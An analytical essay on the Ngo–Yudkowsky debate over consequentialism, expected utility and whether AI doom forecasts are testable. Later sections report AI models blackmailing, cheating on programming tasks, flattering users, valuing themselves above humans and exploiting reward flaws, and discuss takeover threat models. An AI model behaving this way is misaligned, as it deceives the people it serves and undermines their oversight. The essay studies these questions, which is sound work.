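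Yudkowsky also thinks deep learning is a bigger problem for Hanson than for himself, because AI progressed rapidly without needing self-improvement, contrary to Hanson's arguments. That is a reasonable reply to Hanson, but it does not answer Ngo's question of how far to trust Yudkowsky's next abstraction.

Ngo then pointed out that forecasting the future from an argument about self-improvement relies on the hidden premise that nothing else will make the argument much less relevant first. If something else does, the forecast fails even though the argument is sound. Yudkowsky accepted this and said people should learn to state such premises explicitly.

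Accounting for the premise can greatly lower confidence in a forecast. Suppose someone is 95% confident in an argument about self-improving AI and 60% confident in the premise that nothing else will matter more before such an AI exists. They should then be only about 57% confident that events will follow the argument, rather than the 95% they would report if they forgot the premise.

### Which way should doubt push a forecast?

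Yudkowsky called it a truism that abstractions are messy in practice, and said this is of little use unless people can predict in which direction the messiness will shift events. Ngo replied that they can, because it shifts events away from what the abstraction implies.

Both claims can be right, because people who lose confidence in an abstraction rely more on what they would believe without it. Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% if the consequentialism argument applies to AGI, and at 20% if it doesn't. If her confidence that it applies falls from 90% to 60%, her overall probability of catastrophe falls from about 88% to 65%. Bob also says 95% if the argument applies, but he says 85% if it doesn't, because he thinks most other routes to very powerful AI end badly too. The same loss of confidence lowers his overall probability only from 94% to 91%.

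Ngo reasons more like Alice, and Yudkowsky more like Bob. The history of deep learning gives Bob some support. Self-improvement mattered less on the way to powerful AI than Yudkowsky's early writing suggested, but this did not make AI arrive later. Ngo himself remarked that it looked like an early success.

Ngo next argued that if someone had told people in 2008 that a surprising revolution was coming in AI, they should have become less sure that self-improvement was the key to understanding it, even without knowing what the revolution would be. He thought another surprise before AGI would likewise be a reason to doubt the consequentialism argument. Yudkowsky agreed that another revolution was quite possible, but objected to expecting one that happened to solve this particular problem. He compared that to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37.

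Yudkowsky added that he had already allowed for surprises, since he had told people to prepare for a "miracle". Ngo had understood the word to mean an event with negligible probability, so they had spent some of their time arguing over its meaning. When pressed, Yudkowsky put the chance that a miracle would save humanity at less than 10%, largely because people seem too unprepared to take advantage of one. Ngo then said he was much less sure how far they disagreed about AI cognition.

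### Expected utility and the money pump

Yudkowsky connects consequentialism closely with expected utility theory. A *utility* is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome given the action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a satellite-navigation program must choose between a motorway and a back road. The motorway has a 90% chance of taking 20 minutes and a 10% chance of taking 60, for an average of 24. The back road always takes 26. If every minute matters equally, the program should choose the motorway. But suppose a 60-minute drive would make the driver miss a flight, and she considers that as bad as driving for 100 minutes. This changes the utilities but not the probabilities. The motorway's average rises to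 the equivalent of 28 minutes, so the program should choose the back road.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. The agent can compare any two options. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. In that case, it also considers some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. And if it prefers one option to another, it still does when both have the same chance of being replaced by the same third option. *Coherence arguments* are meant to show why an agent should meet such conditions. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent that violates them is liable to lose things it values.

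The best-known coherence argument uses a *money pump*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes as a series of actions that leaves people where they started but with less money. Suppose Alice prefers a red mug to a green one, green to blue, and blue to red. She owns the red mug, and Bob charges her 10 cents for each swap.

| Swap | Why Alice agrees | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Red for blue | She prefers blue to red | 10 cents |
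| Blue for green | She prefers green to blue | 20 cents |
| Green for red | She prefers red to green | 30 cents |

Alice has her red mug back and is 30 cents poorer. After a thousand rounds she will have paid $300 for nothing. No set of utilities can describe her preferences, because red would need a higher number than green, green than blue, and blue than red. If she preferred red to blue instead, she would refuse the first swap and stop losing money.

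Yudkowsky told Ngo that to understand utility as he does, people would need to do a few dozen exercises such as working out how to take money from an agent whose choices seem to violate expected utility theory.

The money pump proves that circular preferences leave an agent worse off if it cares only about its mug and its money and pays for every swap it prefers. Alice could avoid the loss without changing her preferences by looking ahead and refusing the first swap. The pump also applies only to the condition that rules out circular preferences, so the other three conditions need their own arguments.

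### What the pump leaves open

AI Impacts gives the example of an airline passenger who pays to fly in a loop and ends up back home. The airline could claim to have money-pumped her, but she doesn't mind, because she wanted the trip. Whether someone has been exploited depends on what she cares about, which can't be inferred from the money pump.

As a result, any behaviour maximises some utility function, a point Shah used to criticise coherence arguments. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises its utility perfectly if its exact sequence of twitches is assigned a utility of 1 and every other possible history a utility of 0. Coherence alone therefore rules out no behaviour, and it does not imply that a system pursues goals in a worrying sense.

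Shah was replying to an argument he used to hear often, that a superintelligent agent will be rational, must therefore maximise expected utility, and so will seek power and kill everyone. He thinks this assumes what it should prove. An agent that coherently pursues fairly simple goals in the world may well be dangerous, but the mathematics does not show that an intelligent system must have any goals.

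*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defended a more modest version. A system *weakly* has goals if outcomes influence some of its decisions, and *strongly* has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Grace argued that a system with weak goals has a reason to become more coherent, because conflicting drives waste things it values. Shah largely agreed, though neither knew how strong this pressure would be. He was least convinced by the step from being intelligent to having even weak goals, and in 2021 he doubted that GPT-3 cared about anything. That step looks easier today because developers now train models to complete long tasks, not just to continue text.

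A trained network differs from Alice in other ways too. Its developers adjust it to score well on training tasks, and they may never offer it the swaps that would expose a circular preference. It might choose consistently in one setting but quite differently in another. Even if it became fully coherent, we could not infer from the money-pump argument what it wanted, or whether it wanted anything beyond the current task.

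### Health points and fluid dynamics

In a comment on Grace's essay, Ngo made a more basic objection, that the claim about weak and strong goals was unclear rather than false. He did not know what it meant for a real system to maximise expected utility, and he doubted that anyone else did. People usually infer a system's preferences from its behaviour, so Shah's objection applies again.

Ngo compared utility to the health points in computer games, where a character loses points when injured and dies when it has none left. Someone could prove theorems about health points, for example that having more is always good. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, so they must have something like health points. But the theorems would not tell a doctor much about human health, and the precise mathematics might hide how little she understood. Ngo thought that talk of maximising utility has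 the same effect when people use it in place of "pursuing goals".

Kokotajlo answered that such theorems could be extremely useful. Suppose someone proved that doctors deciding which patients to treat first should assign each patient a number of health points, and that a given injury removes about the same number of points from everyone. This would be a big advance in medicine even if nobody had defined "damage" precisely.

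Ngo accepted that health points could help doctors set priorities, much as utilities help economists. But he thought engineers would do badly if they tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, because health points contain no information about cells, tissues or digestion. He thinks people make the same mistake when they use utilities to reason about AGI design. This reply seems right about design, but Kokotajlo's point may still hold. A doctor who doesn't know how a liver works can predict that a patient with severe injuries will die, and a warning about AI might need no more detail than that prediction does.

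In a comment on the published log, Ngo made a similar comparison with physics. He would not know where to start if someone asked him how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy. The theory has no definite meaning there, even though money flows and markets can be turbulent. He called the analogy exaggerated because he does think there is something important about consequentialism. His milder example was cultural evolution, which is a real process, but one people might misunderstand if they assumed that everything true of biological evolution was true of it.

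Part of the difficulty is that Yudkowsky applies the concept of consequentialism so flexibly. Ngo asked him about an agent whose sense of honour makes it turn down money, and then about people's instinct not to kill, which they do not experience as a means to any outcome. Yudkowsky replied that people can be consequentialists without noticing it. He said he could often look at a behaviour for a few seconds and see how it steers towards an outcome, whereas others recognise consequentialism only when someone is consciously weighing consequences. He may well be better at seeing this, but other people cannot easily tell such a skill from a habit of reinterpreting every counterexample.

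Ngo therefore wanted to see the theory make successful predictions in advance. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test, because he saw the theory as more like calculus than like a theory of gravity. He thought people should ask how anyone knows that a real system closely resembles the abstraction, rather than whether the abstraction is powerful. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was clear enough for a real system to resemble it. Neither doubted the mathematics of expected utility, but they disagreed about what it takes to show that it applies to AGI.

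### The best case for the abstraction

The strength of Yudkowsky's position is that it doesn't require humans to be perfect consequentialists. He claims only that they manage to change the world because something inside them resembles a process that predicts outcomes and chooses between them. An AI that could design a new medicine or run a company would need to track the consequences of its actions, so it would probably contain something similar. On this view, the twitching robot is not a counterexample, because nobody would build it to do anything difficult.

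He also explains why the pattern should carry over to very different machines. Evolution selected humans for surviving in their ancestral environment, but they later went to the Moon. He told Ngo that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence for utility than anything in economics. He thinks that although the human brain is large, the structure that makes its behaviour coherent is simple. In his view, simple structures can work in situations only slightly like the ones that produced them.

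This argument generalises from very few cases. Yudkowsky himself says there are only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans, and the first produced the second. But he argues that people who refuse to generalise from them will still make predictions about AGI, and will base those predictions on assumptions they have not examined.

Yudkowsky does not expect AI to share every human trait. In a conversation with him, the blogger Scott Alexander observed that most children whose parents punish them for stealing come to dislike stealing, and only a few learn merely to avoid being caught. He asked why AI systems would not learn the better lesson too. Yudkowsky replied that children build their morality from parts that evolution has given them. Similarly, some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather, but an animal that has not inherited the mechanism will not do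 so however cold it gets.

Yudkowsky estimated that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, of which perhaps 7.5 megabytes describe how to wire the brain. Evolution found those instructions through random mutations over many generations. AI developers use *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts all the connections in a much larger network to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky does not expect this to produce the same built-in tendencies that evolution gave humans.

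He uses humans as a guide to whether AI will pursue goals, but not to whether it will learn to be honest. This is consistent if goal-pursuit is simple and human morality is a complicated product of human history, but nobody has measured how simple either is. One commenter on the published log noticed that some people care more about helping others than about any goal of their own, and wondered whether helpfulness might also be a simple pattern. If it is, AI could learn it in training too.

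### Do trained models have coherent goals?

Researchers can now test the preferences of large language models directly, instead of relying entirely on evidence from humans and evolution. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Larger models chose more coherently, with fewer circular preferences like the ones that cost Alice her money. Some models also showed alarming preferences, including cases where they valued themselves above humans, although their developers had trained them to be harmless assistants.

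This is evidence that utilities have some meaning for trained networks and, in Grace's terms, that these networks have something beyond the weakest kind of goal. But a model can answer questions about imaginary outcomes consistently without working towards those outcomes when it has the chance. It might also be reproducing consistent opinions from the human writing in its training data.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) studied how models fail at tasks. When a model attempts the same task many times, its errors can all point the same way, as they would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or they can scatter at random. The paper measured incoherence as the share of a model's error that was random. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and in several of them the larger models were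 more incoherent. The paper concluded that greater scale alone is unlikely to remove incoherence, and that future accidents may often come from unpredictable behaviour.

These results are compatible. A chess player can want to win every game and still blunder in a different way each time, so random errors on hard tasks do not show that a model lacks stable preferences. Yudkowsky's argument, however, needs a system that can pursue a goal effectively over a long task, and the errors suggest that stable preferences are not enough for that. He could reply that a system capable of taking over would, by definition, have overcome such errors. A more direct test would be to estimate a model's utilities from its answers and then check whether they predict what it does in long, unfamiliar tasks, especially when acting on them would make it do worse at the task its developers set.

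## Must a theory of intelligence predict something new before it is trusted?

Expected utility theory is sound mathematics, but people can reasonably ask why they should trust its conclusions about machines that nobody has built. In September 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky what new facts the theory had ever predicted. They argued for most of an hour without agreeing, and Soares, the moderator, suggested that they had found a "meta-crux".

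A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger dispute. If Alice refuses to cross a bridge only because she thinks it is rusty, her crux is whether it is rusty. A meta-crux is a crux about how to reason. The meta-crux Soares had in mind was which conclusions people may draw from which observations. He thought disagreement about this might explain why Yudkowsky expected a narrow range of outcomes and Ngo a wide one.

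An *advance prediction* is a claim derived from a theory and stated before the observation that tests it. In 1846, for example, astronomers used Newton's theory of gravity to calculate the position of an unseen planet from its pull on Uranus. Observers searched that part of the sky and found Neptune.

### Ngo's case for advance predictions

Ngo argued that when a theory fits existing data very well, people often greatly overestimate how much the data support it. He said that people smarter than either of them had made this mistake. In his view, making predictions that could turn out false is close to the only reliable way to avoid it.

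Suppose Bob tosses a coin ten times and shows Alice the results, and she then thinks of a rule that produces that sequence. She could have found a rule for any sequence, so the match is almost no help in predicting the next toss, even though a random guess would match only once in 1,024 attempts. If she had written the sequence down before Bob tossed the coin, we would have good reason to think she knew something about the coin.

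Ngo also expects deep theories to be useful in unexpected places, as evolution was when biologists derived many new predictions from it. He found it strange that a theory could support such strong claims about future AI but yield nothing new about anything people can already check. He thought the lack of predictions was worse because there are only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans, and a theory of intelligent agency should have led to new findings about at least one of them.

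He called the missing predictions a large warning sign and complained that Yudkowsky was denying that this kind of warning sign exists, but he did not conclude that people should give up on theory.

### Yudkowsky's case against requiring them

Yudkowsky replied that expected utility theory makes plenty of predictions, but that people already believe them for shallower reasons. He imagined an evolutionary psychologist who predicts that humans will enjoy sex, and a sceptic who objects that this is common sense rather than an advance prediction. But evolution explains why people enjoy activities connected with reproduction and not, say, rolling down hills. Similarly, expected utility theory predicts that people will look for a way around a new regulation that stops them from making money.

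Ngo objected that any theory can be made to fit what people already know. Yudkowsky answered that this is true only when people derive the predictions incorrectly, since theories differ in what they really imply about the past. Ngo accepted that, but said they were disputing whether Yudkowsky had derived his predictions correctly. Advance predictions help here because someone who doesn't know the result can't adjust the derivation to reach it.

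Yudkowsky said he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed advance predictions, but he doesn't have one. He thinks people should still reason as well as they can without it. Someone lost in a forest has no tested theory of forests but can try to work out which way is north. They should be less confident than someone with a map, and Yudkowsky said he limits his own confidence for the same reason. If his argument were as secure as thermodynamics, he would dismiss hopes of survival as he dismisses perpetual motion machines, but he instead tells people to watch for a miracle. He added that superforecasters often make well-calibrated predictions without any explicit theory.

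The forest comparison justifies making a guess, but not being very sure of it. Giving a miracle less than a 10% chance of saving humanity is a confident forecast for someone without a map. He also lacks the long record of short-range forecasts that superforecasters have and others can check.

Yudkowsky accepts advance predictions as evidence for a theory and objects only to requiring them. When he and Ngo later discussed GPT-3, he counted it as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had helped to build it, because Amodei seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction".

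He also offered Ngo a prediction about AI. If developers train a large network until it can solve many new problems, he expects it to value some outcomes more than others, to consider some futures more likely than others, and to allocate limited resources by roughly multiplying value by likelihood. The later finding that larger language models make more coherent choices mildly supports this, although the models may only be copying human writing.

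### Old evidence and new predictions in science

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out. He admired Einstein's general relativity because it gave a definite figure for how much the Sun bends starlight, and measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have proved it wrong.

Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology. A follower of Adler can say that a man who tries to drown a child felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime. The same follower can say that a man who risks his life to save the child also felt inferior, and needed to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Ngo has a similar worry about consequentialism, since Yudkowsky can see both accepting money and refusing it for the sake of honour as steering towards an outcome.

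But Popper's test can be too strict. Though he valued the theory of natural selection, he once doubted that it was testable, and later publicly changed his mind about its testability.

Imre Lakatos was more forgiving, and thought scientists are right to protect a promising theory from early failures by changing the assumptions around it, as long as the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and assumed there was another planet. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where it should be, and Neptune was found close to that position. He later proposed a planet named Vulcan to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Einstein explained the orbit in 1915 without an extra planet.

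Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years before general relativity explained it, but physicists still regard it as strong evidence for the theory. In 1980, Clark Glymour pointed out that this is awkward for Bayesians, and philosophers now call it the *problem of old evidence*. If Alice is already certain that an observation is correct, she gives it a probability of 1 whether or not a new theory is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the observation should not change her confidence in the theory.

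One common answer is that a researcher should ask how likely the observation would have seemed if she hadn't known about it. Yudkowsky gave much the same answer when he told Ngo that sceptics lack a sense of how differently people might have turned out. His point works well for evolution and sex, because without evolution there would be little reason to expect people to enjoy reproducing. It is less useful in his dispute with Ngo, because both of them think people have preferences and choose actions by what they expect to happen, so this fact cannot favour either side's view of AGI.

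Elie Zahar, who developed Lakatos's ideas, suggested in 1973 that an old fact can count as a new prediction if nobody used it to construct the theory. Mercury's orbit passes this test fairly well, since Einstein did not adjust his equations to fit it. Human preferences pass less easily as a prediction of expected utility theory, because Daniel Bernoulli proposed an early version of the theory in 1738 to explain how sensible people treat gambles.

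Economists have since tested the theory on people, with mixed results. In the usual version of an example from Maurice Allais (1953), people make two choices:

| Choice | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

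Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, their first choice implies that 0.11 × U($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U($5 million), and their second implies that it is smaller, so no set of utilities fits both choices.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that anyone who associates utility mainly with economics is thinking of it much too narrowly. His version of utility theory requires minds to fit it only roughly, so Allais's example does not refute it. But it avoids refutation by predicting less, so it also gains weaker support when its predictions come true.

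### Gravity and probability theory

After MIRI published the log, Yudkowsky suggested in a comment exchange, reprinted in the log of his discussion with Shah, that Ngo was confusing two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity is an empirical theory, which describes how the world happens to work and could have been false. Probability theory is a tool for reasoning, and its theorems hold whatever the world is like. Finding Neptune was evidence for the theory of gravity, but nobody trusts probability theory because of a discovery like that. Yudkowsky regards expected utility as a tool too, so he told Ngo to ask how well it fits a real system.

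He was partly responding to an answer Ngo had given during their debate. When asked for a new prediction that came from probability theory, Ngo had mentioned applications of the central limit theorem. According to this theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities roughly follows a bell curve. For example, the total of a hundred dice rolls should be between 317 and 383 about 95% of the time.

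Anyone can check this, but they would really be checking the dice. If the total kept coming out near 400, they would conclude that the dice were loaded and keep the theorem. Similarly, a litre of water mixed with a litre of alcohol makes noticeably less than two litres. This shows that people can't find the volume of such a mixture by adding the two volumes, but it doesn't refute arithmetic.

Yudkowsky's distinction therefore seems correct, and Ngo was wrong to treat the central limit theorem as comparable to the discovery of Neptune. But the distinction does not remove the need for evidence. If no observation could refute expected utility theory, we can't predict what an AGI will do from the theory alone. We also need the empirical claim that an AGI will closely resemble the abstraction, and that claim could be false. We can't yet test it on an AGI the way we can test whether dice are fair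 by rolling them, so Yudkowsky has to infer the resemblance from humans, natural selection and the demands of difficult tasks.

Ngo wasn't sure that the abstraction was definite enough to resemble anything. When Yudkowsky called something a prediction of consequentialism, Ngo felt much as he would if the investor George Soros called it a prediction of "reflexivity", Soros's theory that investors' beliefs alter the markets they are trying to understand. Ngo said he would prefer a full explanation of the concept. Yudkowsky found that hard to give, so Ngo asked for predictions instead, much as he might ask someone to bet. Asking for predictions is a useful test because a person with only a suggestive metaphor will struggle to say beforehand what it rules out.

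During the debate, Yudkowsky had asked whether he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a successful prediction, though he thought this would be cheap. One commenter took the idea more seriously and suggested reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Many such programs rely on the Bellman equation, which in simplified form is:

V(state) = reward now + highest expected V among the available next states

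V is the total reward the program can expect from a given state onwards. The program can start with random values and keep correcting them until they are consistent with one another. Choosing the highest value then gives the best behaviour. DeepMind used this method to build a program that plays Atari games. Ngo found the example helpful but wanted more time to decide how much it supported Yudkowsky. The example shows that expected utility is useful to engineers who deliberately build it into a program, but it doesn't show that a network will develop something similar without being designed to.

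### Wentworth's bacteria

The alignment researcher John Wentworth offered the kind of prediction Ngo had asked for. Suppose a bacterium can turn substance A into substance B or B into A, and each conversion uses one unit of energy. If it runs both reactions at once, it ends up with the same substances and two fewer units of energy, much as Alice lost money by trading her mugs in a circle. Wentworth predicted that the bacterium would suppress one of the reactions, depending on which substance is more plentiful.

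He then extended this to any number of reactions. At any moment, it should be possible to assign a value to every substance in the cell so that the cell suppresses all reactions that use up more value than they produce. In the example, turning A into B is worthwhile only if B is worth at least as much as A plus a unit of energy, and turning B into A only if A is worth at least as much as B plus a unit of energy. Both conditions can't hold if energy has any value, so the cell shouldn't run both reactions at the same time.

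This version doesn't involve uncertainty. Wentworth sketched another that does, for organisms that store resources such as fat. In it, the value of a stored resource is a weighted average of its values in the environments the organism may face later. The weights act as probabilities and should be consistent across resources.

Wentworth counted this as an advance prediction because he had not seen experimental results on it. Biochemists already knew that cells tend to switch off one of two opposing pathways, so the simplest case is not new. The claim that a single set of values fits a whole network of reactions is much bolder.

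Wentworth expected exceptions, because cells sometimes burn energy to keep a substance at a steady level or to respond quickly to a change, and his simple model leaves this out. If biologists found a cell that appeared to waste energy, he would expect them to discover that the waste did something useful. Another commenter complained that this seemed to protect the theory from any failure. Wentworth replied that the expectation was itself a test, and that if biologists examined the anomaly and found no hidden benefit, it would count very heavily against expected utility theory.

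Astronomers treated Uranus and Mercury this way, keeping the theory and looking for something hidden. They found it for Uranus but not for Mercury. Nobody has said how long biologists should search for a hidden benefit before they give up, and Wentworth's test would be stricter if he set a limit beforehand.

Ngo welcomed the prediction and thought that collecting more like it was one of the most promising ways to reduce the disagreement between Yudkowsky and other people. But its success would provide little direct evidence about AGI, because bacteria don't plan, and natural selection had billions of years to remove waste from them. Wentworth himself distinguishes coherence from consequentialism. A system can use its resources consistently without predicting outcomes, and a system that pursues outcomes can be quite wasteful if it has plenty of resources. Ngo thought Yudkowsky would see the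 two ideas as much more closely connected.

### Who has to show that the theory fits?

Another commenter compared expected utility with thermodynamics. A heat engine can turn only a limited fraction of its heat into work, and the limit depends on the temperatures it operates between. Between 600 and 300 kelvin, for example, the limit is 50%. If an inventor demonstrated an engine that seemed to reach 60%, the commenter would suspect a hidden source of energy before doubting thermodynamics. Only many such engines, or a better theory, would change his mind.

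Someone else pointed out that the limit applies only to heat engines. An electric motor isn't a heat engine, so it can convert over 90% of its energy into work without breaking any law. People therefore have to know what kind of machine they have before using the limit, and Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree about what kind of machine an AGI would be. Engineers have also confirmed thermodynamics in many measurements, and Yudkowsky told Ngo that he did not have that kind of support.

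A third commenter thought that some theories are so deep that people who understand them can no longer imagine a world where the theories are false. For instance, physicists once only observed that energy is conserved, but they now know that this follows from the laws of physics being the same at all times. On this view, to dismiss such a theory, Ngo had to name a specific difference between AGI and the cases the theory covers, and show that the difference undermines Yudkowsky's conclusion. Asking for predictions wasn't enough, and the commenter suspected that Ngo wanted them as a shortcut.

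Ngo answered that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong person. If people had to accept every grand theory until they found its exact flaw, they would also have to accept theories that link AGI to capitalism, symbolic logic or ethics. He considered all of these useful ways to look at AGI. But Yudkowsky's conclusions depend on expected utility being much more fundamental than that, and Ngo did not think Yudkowsky had shown that it is.

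One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that bad grand theories have obvious counterexamples. For example, the defender said, someone who sees AGI as the next stage of capitalism would have trouble explaining an AGI that kills everyone and ends all competition. Ngo thought such a person could easily explain it, either by calling the deaths another sign that capitalism is becoming more destructive or by saying with Marx that capitalism contains the seeds of its own destruction. When asked how to tell a real counterexample from one the theory can absorb, the defender could only say, "You know it when you see it."

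Naming a specific difference is still the best kind of criticism, because both sides can then examine it. But people can withhold belief without finding one. If Bob shows Alice a complicated proof that she is about to win the lottery, she can reasonably doubt it without knowing which line is wrong.

### The theorist and the outside observer

The same defender admitted that a crackpot would reason the same way, but advised people with good reasons for their theory to trust their intuitions and assume they are not crackpots. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky should trust his own intuitions, but he was asking what other people should believe if they don't have time to absorb and evaluate those intuitions.

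An expert can know something without being able to prove it to others. A doctor who has seen thousands of rashes may recognise a rare disease at once, and she may be right to feel sure even if she can't explain what she noticed. A stranger who hears only that she is sure has much less evidence, because mistaken doctors can feel just as sure.

Difficult tests of a theory can tell an outsider a great deal about whether it is correct, even though the theorist may learn almost nothing from them. Suppose one in twenty people who sincerely claim to have a deep theory of some subject is right. An outsider who can't judge the theory itself should start by giving it a 5% chance of being correct. Suppose also that people with a correct theory pass a certain difficult test 80% of the time and the others pass it 10% of the time. One success multiplies the odds by 8, which raises the outsider's probability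 to about 30%. A second, independent success raises it to 77%.

Outsiders can also study the argument, which takes longer but doesn't require waiting for predictions. Many of Yudkowsky's critics have done this for years, but they may still lack whatever experience makes the theory seem obvious to him. He told Ngo that many people have never worked with a simple idea that correctly explains cases it doesn't seem to cover.

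Yudkowsky suspected that Ngo set this standard because he wanted a public show of humility, but Ngo said he was defending a kind of rigour that would be valuable "even if you're the only person in the world". Theorists can fool themselves, and a failed prediction may be the first sign of it.

### The charge that stories of doom are unfalsifiable

The argument became more hostile in 2025. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is by the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and begins by noting that critics think their work will destroy the world. They charged Yudkowsky and Soares with explaining every result after the fact and never making clear predictions. They agreed that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence, but they wanted the theory to make testable predictions about earlier systems.

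In online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares listed cases of AI models behaving badly, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery. They took these as signs that AI develops "alien" drives that only partly overlap with helpfulness. Barnett and colleagues replied that these behaviours are rare and that humans show all of them too. They also argued that if Yudkowsky and Soares were right, people would expect to catch AI models plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely or never happens.

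This last argument is hard to reconcile with the essay's title. If the theory predicts that people would catch such plots, it is falsifiable and the evidence counts against it. Barnett and colleagues' complaint is more consistent if they mean that Yudkowsky and Soares keep revising what the theory predicts.

S.K. answered the essay point by point in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. S.K. argued that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model would gain nothing by trying. S.K. also thought some behaviour was alien, such as the obsession with spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed, and that even human drives would not be very reassuring, since humans have committed genocide.

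The reply about plots is plausible, but if weak AI will behave well whether or not the theory is true, the theory can't gain support from this period either. Yudkowsky and Soares also can't treat the listed misbehaviour as evidence for their view unless they accept that good behaviour is at least weak evidence against it. If a model is more likely to misbehave when the theory is true, it must also be less likely to behave well.

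Yudkowsky and Soares discount chatbots' friendliness because developers train them repeatedly until they sound friendly, so friendly words are weak evidence of what is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. But people trust the coworker because they know a lot about human motives, and they know much less about the motives of AI. Barnett and colleagues therefore assume some of what they are trying to prove.

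Barnett and colleagues also named a specific difference between evolution and gradient descent, as Ngo's critics had demanded in 2021. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network itself. They concluded that gradient descent is more like a person's upbringing than like evolution. For example, someone raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

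S.K. objected that people often break the sexual rules they grew up with. Another critic pointed out that developers choose a fairly simple measure of error and a rule for reducing it, rather than each connection, and that this measure and rule would easily fit in a genome. Several different sets of goals might also lead to the same behaviour in training, however precise the adjustments are. These objections are serious, but they concern how training works, which researchers can study.

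Some defenders of the pessimists reject this charge, arguing that a theory is testable only relative to a rival. Compared with people who thought AGI was impossible in their lifetimes, or that AI would remain a passive tool, the pessimists made risky predictions that have done well. Their theory is hard to test only against optimists who also expected powerful AI agents but think these agents will be safe. If the two sides predict the same events until AI can take over, the optimists' theory is just as hard to test.

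Others answered that this symmetry is incomplete, because a claim that something can happen is harder to refute than a claim that it won't. MIRI suggested on its early blog that an AI could be charismatic. This has held up, but if the models of 2025 had lacked charisma, MIRI could have said that later ones would be charismatic.

Vague theories can still lose support. Suppose Alice's theory gives a 50% chance that each new AI model will be easy to control, and Bob's gives 90%. If nine of the next ten models are easy to control, the results favor Bob's theory by a factor of about 40, although none of them contradicts Alice's. If only five are easy to control, the results favor Alice's theory by a factor of about 165. This works only if both state their probabilities in advance.

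Some predictions also concern things that other people already knew. Yudkowsky's supporters sometimes credit him with foreseeing that AI systems would exploit flaws in their rewards. Researchers had seen this in 1998, before MIRI existed, when they rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles. Yudkowsky may deserve credit for taking the problem seriously, but his prediction doesn't show that his theory revealed anything new.

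A claim that nobody can test yet may still be true, as some claims about the far side of the Moon were before spacecraft could photograph it. One commenter argued that an untestable claim is suspicious when someone makes it with high confidence. The objection that a claim is unfalsifiable is therefore much stronger against putting the probability of an AI takeover above 98% than against calling a takeover a serious possibility. It also counts against anyone who is almost certain that a takeover won't happen. Barnett and colleagues point out that developers made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by finding and fixing problems, but none of those models was strong enough to show whether the same approach works on a superintelligence.

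## Why do rival forecasts of the future so rarely get tested against each other?

To score their theories against each other, two people must both state probabilities in advance and disagree about an event in the near future. Researchers who argue about AI risk have rarely found such an event, even when they searched for one. They also disagree about what a forecast should look like, since some argue from one expected future and others from many.

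### Mainlines and miracles

Someone with a mainline forecast wants a reason to expect anything else. Suppose Alice expects the railway to cancel the last train home, so she books a hotel. When a friend says he hopes the train will run, Alice asks why it would. Bob has no default expectation, so he keeps his bag packed, watches the departure board and sees no need to explain why the train might run. If they argue, Alice will find Bob vague, and Bob will feel that she wants him to defend a claim he never made.

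Yudkowsky argues like Alice. His mainline ends in catastrophe, so he calls good outcomes "miracles", meaning welcome surprises that his model does not predict. When he and Ngo discussed this in September 2021, Yudkowsky said Ngo seemed to expect a particular miracle involving consequentialism, which would not be a miracle to Ngo because Ngo's model did not rule it out. Ngo thought this was partly right, but he had in mind a broad range of ways Yudkowsky could be wrong about consequentialism. He mostly wanted to ask about Yudkowsky's model, not to make specific claims of his own.

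Yudkowsky therefore had little to argue against. He worried that the conversation had become too general, and wanted to start from specific ideas and rebut them one by one. This is a reasonable way to test a single plan, but it works badly when someone's hope rests on many plans. Suppose Bob can imagine ten ways for things to go well, each with an independent 5% chance. Alice would be right that each one will probably fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%.

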